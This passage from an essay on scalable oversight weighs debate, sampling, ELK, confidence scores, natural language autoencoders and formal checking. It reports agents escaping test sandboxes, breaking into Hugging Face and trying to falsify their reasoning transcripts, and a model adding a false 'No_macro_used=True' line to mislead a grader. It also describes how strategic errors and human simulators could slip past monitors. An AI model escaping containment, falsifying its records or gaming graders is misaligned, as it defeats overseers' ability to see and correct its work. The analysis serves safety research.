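But an overseer can also lose access to the facts if the AI alters the record. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their closed test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the events, mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR found the agents had looked extensively into how to falsify or delete these transcripts, because the agents expected a scorer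 to see them. METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out having missed better attempts. The investigators also couldn't question the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers.

The conclusion depends heavily on its last condition. Better aids helped people who sent translations catch more bad ones while rejecting fewer good ones, so a person's detection rate can improve even if what they can't observe stays the same. An overseer who misses a large share of errors may also let few through if the AI is rarely wrong. If an AI is wrong once in 10,000 outputs, an overseer who misses half of its errors accepts one wrong output in 20,000. That rate may be good enough for identifying shirt colors, but not when a single error can do irreversible harm.

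### Accidental and strategic errors

Errors in the everyday cases were mostly accidents. When speech recognition software invents a sentence during a pause, it does so whether or not the reader could notice. Training on human approval makes errors depend more on whether people can notice them, because raters penalize only the errors they notice.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors in a batch of work, 50 each of two kinds, and raters catch 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. Suppose also that each round of training reduces each kind of error by the share that raters caught.

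| | Errors that are easy to catch | Errors that are hard to catch | Share caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50 |
| After one round | 5 | 45 | 18% | 41 |
| After two rounds | 0.5 | 40.5 | 11% | 36.5 |

The raters' detection rate falls from 50% to 11%, even though they are as skilled as before and the model makes fewer errors of both kinds. The rate falls because most of the remaining errors are hard for them to catch. This happens without any deception. If an AI deliberately made 100 errors, all of the hard-to-catch kind, 90 would get past the raters.

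The everyday cases may therefore understate the problem. The difference is one of degree, because developers had already trained models such as GPT-4o partly on human ratings, though the grocery app was not trained this way.

Anthropic found a small example of an apparently strategic error while testing its model Claude Mythos Preview before release. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a task in which the model was told not to use macros (shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code). The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Output from a tool that turns the model's internal activity into text suggested that the model had added the line to mislead a grader. Someone reading the whole script could have found the macro, but a hurried grader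 might have looked only for a statement that the model had complied.

In another test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model's instructions described the tool's output as hidden from the user but told it to report results accurately. It answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. A user who redid the calculation would find nothing wrong, and only a record of the tool's output would show that the report was incomplete. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model had worked out 491 in advance and registered the mismatch only as it gave its answer, so they don't interpret this as planned deception.

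Strategic errors may be easier to detect than accidents, because a model that hides a shortcut has to represent it somehow, and this may leave traces in its internal activity. An app that misreads 6 mg as 8 mg may contain no correct reading to find. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that the task's designers did not intend. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built probes to detect this signal in real time, using simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Patients and blind users have no comparable tool, so their results can't show how much such evidence would help.

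### Whether everyday users are a fair comparison

Professional overseers might do much better than everyday users, who are often in a hurry, are not trained to find errors or paid to check for them, and may have no colleague to ask. An AI company can employ specialists, give them days instead of seconds, keep complete records and run a model hundreds of times.

These advantages help less when people don't have a suitable way to check the AI's output. The physicians who judged discharge instructions were experts on the content, but most would have given patients a faulty warning about painkillers. Paid freelancers who spent about 20 minutes researching each question became more confident even in the AI's wrong answers. Trained laboratory judges did better when they could rely on verified quotations, which suggests that training and time help most when people have evidence to work with.

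Institutions also have to use the safeguards they have. OpenAI concluded that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach but, as Henry points out, the system wasn't running at the time.

The most important advantage institutions have is probably that they can create tests with known answers. A company can plant errors in an AI's work and count how many its reviewers catch, while a blind person at home can't measure what share of errors they catch. But people can plant only the kinds of errors they can think of. The errors planted in the Spanish translations were probably easier to find than the errors in the physicians' unedited Chinese translations, and a stronger AI's errors may differ even more from the ones its reviewers practiced on.

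### Debate and critiques

The translation experiments offer some support for debate. People benefited most from aids that let them compare two texts in their own language, and a debate similarly gives the judge two answers and the evidence for each. An opposing debater also looks for errors that the judge would miss, whereas touch or backtranslation reveals only certain kinds of error. This matters more if the AI is strategic, because its errors may fall mostly where the judge is least able to catch them.

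The cases give weaker support to critiques. Written explanations of translation faults, the closest everyday counterpart to critiques, led people to abandon many correct decisions because they couldn't check the explanations. A patient who reads two chatbots' arguments about chest pain would have the same difficulty. The cases therefore support debate when the judge can verify what the debaters cite, but much less when both sides rely on facts the judge can't check.

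### Comparing several models

When blind users compared nine image descriptions, disagreements showed them which claims to doubt. The main obstacle is correlated errors. If each model is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and some common cause makes all of them wrong together in a share *c*, the chance that all *k* models are wrong is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*r*ᵏ, where *r* = (*e* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Here *r* is each model's chance of being wrong when the common cause is absent, assuming that those other errors are independent. With an error rate of 10%, the results are:

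| Share of cases in which all models fail together | One model | Two models | Three models | Nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1.0% | 0.1% | Almost zero |
| 1% | 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Adding more models soon stops helping, because it can't reduce the error rate below *c*. The overseer can't estimate *c* from how often the models agree, since agreement on a wrong answer looks the same as agreement on a right one. To measure *c*, the overseer needs the correct answers for at least a sample of cases.

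Different models can make the same mistake because a photograph is blurred or because they learned the same error from the same public text. Training on approval can also leave models with shared mistakes, because if raters at different companies have similar blind spots, training will remove similar errors from each company's models and leave similar ones behind. Comparing models' answers would then become less useful as the models improved. People checking an AI's work can also share its mistakes, as when a clinician's memory and an AI scribe's note both contain an interpreter's error.

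*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a way to combine several weak overseers without requiring them to agree on the right answer. Each overseer scores both the action that a stronger AI proposes and a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The method adds up the differences between the two scores, multiplies the total by a number λ, and subtracts the result from the AI's own score for the action. The proposed action goes ahead unless the overseers see a large difference, in which case the AI takes the default.

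After each action, λ changes according to whether the action did harm:

new λ = λ + η(loss − α)

Here α is the highest acceptable rate of harm, η sets the size of each adjustment, and the loss is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one. With α at 5%, each harmful action raises λ 19 times as much as a harmless one lowers it. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm will not exceed α if a large enough λ eliminates harmful actions. In one of their tests, weaker overseers restrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent on programming tasks.

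The proof requires someone to observe whether each action did harm. If people notice only half of the harmful actions, the method can keep the rate of noticed harm at 5% while the true rate reaches 10%. If they notice 43%, the share of wrong labels that the blind participants caught, the true rate could reach nearly 12%. The guarantee therefore depends on overseers recognizing harm afterwards, which may be easy when a program crashes but hard when advice is subtly bad.

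### Splitting a judgment into smaller ones

Small questions can help people check AI output, as question-and-answer tables for translations show, but people can still miss whatever the questions don't cover. Small checks can also be correct without settling the main question. In one case, freelancers correctly confirmed parts of an explanation, but those parts applied equally to both possible answers.

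In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) divide questions among specialists who can rule out wrong answers even when they can't find the right one. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient's illness isn't a heart condition without knowing what it is. For each multiple-choice question, the researchers pick one option at random and ask the relevant specialist whether it is correct.

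Suppose there are four options and a specialist has ruled one out. If the AI chose a wrong answer, there is a one in three chance that it chose the option the specialist ruled out. So if the AI chooses ruled-out options on 10% of such questions, it is probably wrong on about 30% and right on 70%. For *K* options, the estimate is

accuracy = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

where *q* is the share of these questions on which the AI avoided the ruled-out option. With *q* at 0.9 and four options, this gives 0.7. Each rejection carries less information than a full answer, so an equally precise estimate would need nearly four times as many of them.

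A hospital could use this method to learn how often an AI is wrong, even if no single doctor could answer every question, but a patient can't use it to learn whether a particular diagnosis is wrong. The method also depends on specialists being right when they reject an option, and it needs a specialist for every option, so it doesn't help when the right answer lies outside all of their fields.

### Confidence and abstention

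Evidence on confidence displays is mixed. Quality estimates improved physicians' overall decisions about translations but were poor at stopping dangerous ones. Caption software labelled an alligator a horse with almost complete confidence. A confidence score is useful only if someone has checked it against correct answers and found, for instance, that answers marked 90% are right about 90% of the time. A score that is accurate for easy questions may not be accurate for questions too hard for anyone to check.

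Abstention spares the user from having to detect an error, but the grocery app could abstain only when its own probabilities looked doubtful.

Neither method offers much protection against a strategic AI, which could express confidence in a false answer or answer when it should abstain. Developers can make this harder by basing the decision to abstain on something the model doesn't write, such as the fixed limits in the grocery app or a probe of the model's internal activity.

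### Asking an expert to check a sample

The American rule on medical translations requires human review of important text, even if no one suspects a mistake. Reviewing a random sample is another option, and it also shows how often the AI is wrong.

Experts have to check far more outputs to find an error when errors are rare. If 10% of outputs are wrong, an expert who never misses an error has to check 29 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 1% are wrong, the expert has to check 299, and if 0.1% are wrong, about 3,000. An expert who catches only half of the errors they see has to check roughly twice as many.

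A random sample can measure a common fault but gives little protection against a rare, deliberate one. If an expert checks 5% of an AI's outputs, any particular harmful output has a 95% chance of escaping review. Checking more of the important outputs improves the chance of catching harmful ones among them. The overseer should also choose the sample after the AI has finished, and give no sign beforehand of what it will include, to keep a strategic AI from behaving well only when someone is checking.

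### Eliciting latent knowledge

Most of these proposals give the overseer more evidence about an AI's work from the outside. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, instead addresses how to get an AI to report what it already knows.

Their main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI considers many sequences of actions and predicts what the vault's camera would show after each one. It then carries out the sequence whose predicted video people would like best. Most sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people can judge only the video. A sequence that replaced the diamond with a convincing fake or tampered with the camera could look as good as one that kept the diamond safe.

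People could install more cameras, much as a blind user might look for another independent check. Christiano and colleagues agree that this would be sensible but warn that a sufficiently capable AI might fool all the sensors. They also think it is dangerous to depend on staying ahead of an AI that is searching for plans to deceive people.

The AI presumably has to represent a swap internally to predict what the camera will show afterward. Developers could therefore add a "reporter," a part of the model that uses this internal information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer and hope that it stayed truthful in harder ones.

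Two kinds of reporter could pass this training. A "direct translator" reports what the AI has worked out about the vault. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

| What happens in the vault | What a person would believe | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | It is there | It is there | It is there |
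| A thief openly takes it | It is gone | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief swaps it for a convincing fake | It is there | It is gone | It is there |

Training includes only situations like the ones in the top two rows, where both reporters give the same answers. Developers can't tell which reporter they have until someone fools the people watching, which is when they need a truthful answer. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives the example of a questioner who asks a model whether it is now completely honest. The model calculates what the questioner is most likely to believe and answers yes.

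Labeling mistakes make the problem worse. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that people label the training cases correctly. But suppose something fools people into mislabeling 20 of 1,000 cases. A human simulator could match all 1,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator would match only 980, so training would favor the simulator. The everyday cases suggest that such mistakes will be common unless developers use only questions whose answers people can check independently.

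Translation software can produce a similar result by accident, for example when a backtranslation corrects an error in the translation and shows the sender what they expected to see.

Christiano and colleagues also consider ways to make the training cases more informative. One person could operate the vault, try to fool a second person, and then label what really happened. A reporter could still pass by simulating a more careful person who checks for every trick a human might devise. It would miss a trick that relied on physics unknown to humans.

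AI assistants trained through debate or task decomposition could teach people more about the world. But even if those assistants were honest, the vault AI might have learned things that would take far more computation to explain than to learn. For example, training an AI to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one to explain why they fold that way. If people instead adopted the vault AI's way of describing the world, they might find nothing in it that they recognized as a diamond.

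Another proposal rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state, assuming that a human simulator would ignore most of that information. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities that a person would find plausible. Its answers would then vary with the internal state without reflecting what the AI knew.

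These arguments are about the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they find one plausible way for it to fail, without estimating how likely that failure is. Their analysis shows that good answers on questions people can check don't rule out a human simulator, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one.

### Turning a model's internal activity into text

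Researchers are trying to read models' internal activity directly. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully explaining how neural networks work, but Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to research that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is concern that reading models' outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking internally. The team found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

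One such tool is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used in the Mythos Preview case. At each step, a language model represents its state as a long list of numbers. One copy of the model turns the list into a short text, and another turns that text back into numbers. Training rewards the pair for recovering the original list. The researchers score the recovery from 0, which is no better than always guessing the average, to 1, which is perfect. Their autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

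This resembles backtranslation. Someone who reads the text is like a person reading a translation from a language they don't know. Software can still measure how well the round trip restored the original, but a close match doesn't prove that the text is true.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this by training two versions of the tool for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from another AI's honest descriptions of text and the other from deliberately false ones. After training, the two recovered the numbers almost equally well, scoring 0.70 and 0.68, even though 99.3% of the second version's claims were implausible. Even in the first version, only 7.6% of claims were plausible. One likely explanation is that both versions usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and that word may carry much of the information needed to recover the numbers.

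Anthropic's tool for Claude Opus 4.6 does better. In the same research, 64% of its claims about general themes were plausible, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about other details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the text for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across several neighboring words.

Those percentages come from claims about the passage the model was reading, which researchers can check. Claims about what the model believes are more important for safety but much harder to verify. In one test, Opus 4.6 had a chance to blackmail an engineer and declined. Its written reasoning did not mention suspecting a test, but the tool produced the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." Nobody can observe the model's beliefs to confirm that it suspected one.

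The researchers looked for indirect evidence by changing how much a situation resembled a test. The tool found signs of suspicion more often in tests than in real use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. It flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and both were conversations about designing tests. These results support the tool's readings on average but can't confirm any particular one. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a shorter public account, states that the tool "revealed" that Mythos Preview was thinking about how to avoid detection when it cheated on a training task. That claim is stronger than the evidence allows, given how often the tool gets details wrong.

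The tool is more convincing when it leads to something researchers can check another way. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the tool's text suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. In another experiment, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the tool's text and fed the corresponding change back into the model. About half the time, the model then changed the rhyme it was writing.

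This approach avoids one cause of the human simulator problem, because training rewards the tool for recovering numbers and doesn't directly reward it for matching what people believe. But training doesn't reward truth either, so people still need independent evidence before they rely on what they read.

### Tasks that software can check

Mathematics offers a much stronger check. A proof assistant such as Lean is software that checks proofs written in a formal language. A small core program checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results according to fixed rules. The check doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof is or who wrote it, so a person who can't follow the argument can rely on the result even if the AI that wrote the proof was trying to deceive them.

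The person still has to know what the formal theorem means. If an AI mistranslates a question into formal language, it may prove the wrong thing. For example, any statement about all prime numbers divisible by four is provable, because there are no such primes. A reader who doesn't know the formal language may not notice an impossible condition like this one. But the statement of a theorem is usually far shorter than its proof, so an expert may be able to check it in minutes.

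Other tasks have weaker checkers or none at all.

| Task | What software can verify | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every step | Whether the theorem is the one they wanted |
| Finding the factors of a number | That the factors multiply to give the number | Nothing further |
| Computer program | That it passes tests or meets a formal specification | Whether these cover everything the program should do |
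| Quoting a document | That the words appear in it | Whether the quotation is relevant and fair |
| Identifying a medicine | A barcode or electronic tag | Whether the medicine suits the patient |
| Translation | That numbers and some names match | Whether the meaning is the same |
| Medical advice | Some calculations, such as a dose based on weight | The diagnosis and whether the advice fits it |
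| Plan for making an AI safe | Its calculations and any code | Whether the plan would work |

Computer programs are harder to check than proofs but easier to check than medical advice. A formal proof that a program meets its specification covers every input, but ordinary tests cover only the inputs someone tried. An AI trained to pass those tests may do so without solving the problem, which is a form of reward hacking.

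For some everyday tasks, people don't have to judge the AI because they can use a better source. A blind person who scans a tag on a medicine box doesn't need an AI to read the label. No comparable tag can show whether a headache is dangerous, or show in advance whether a plan to control a future AI will work.
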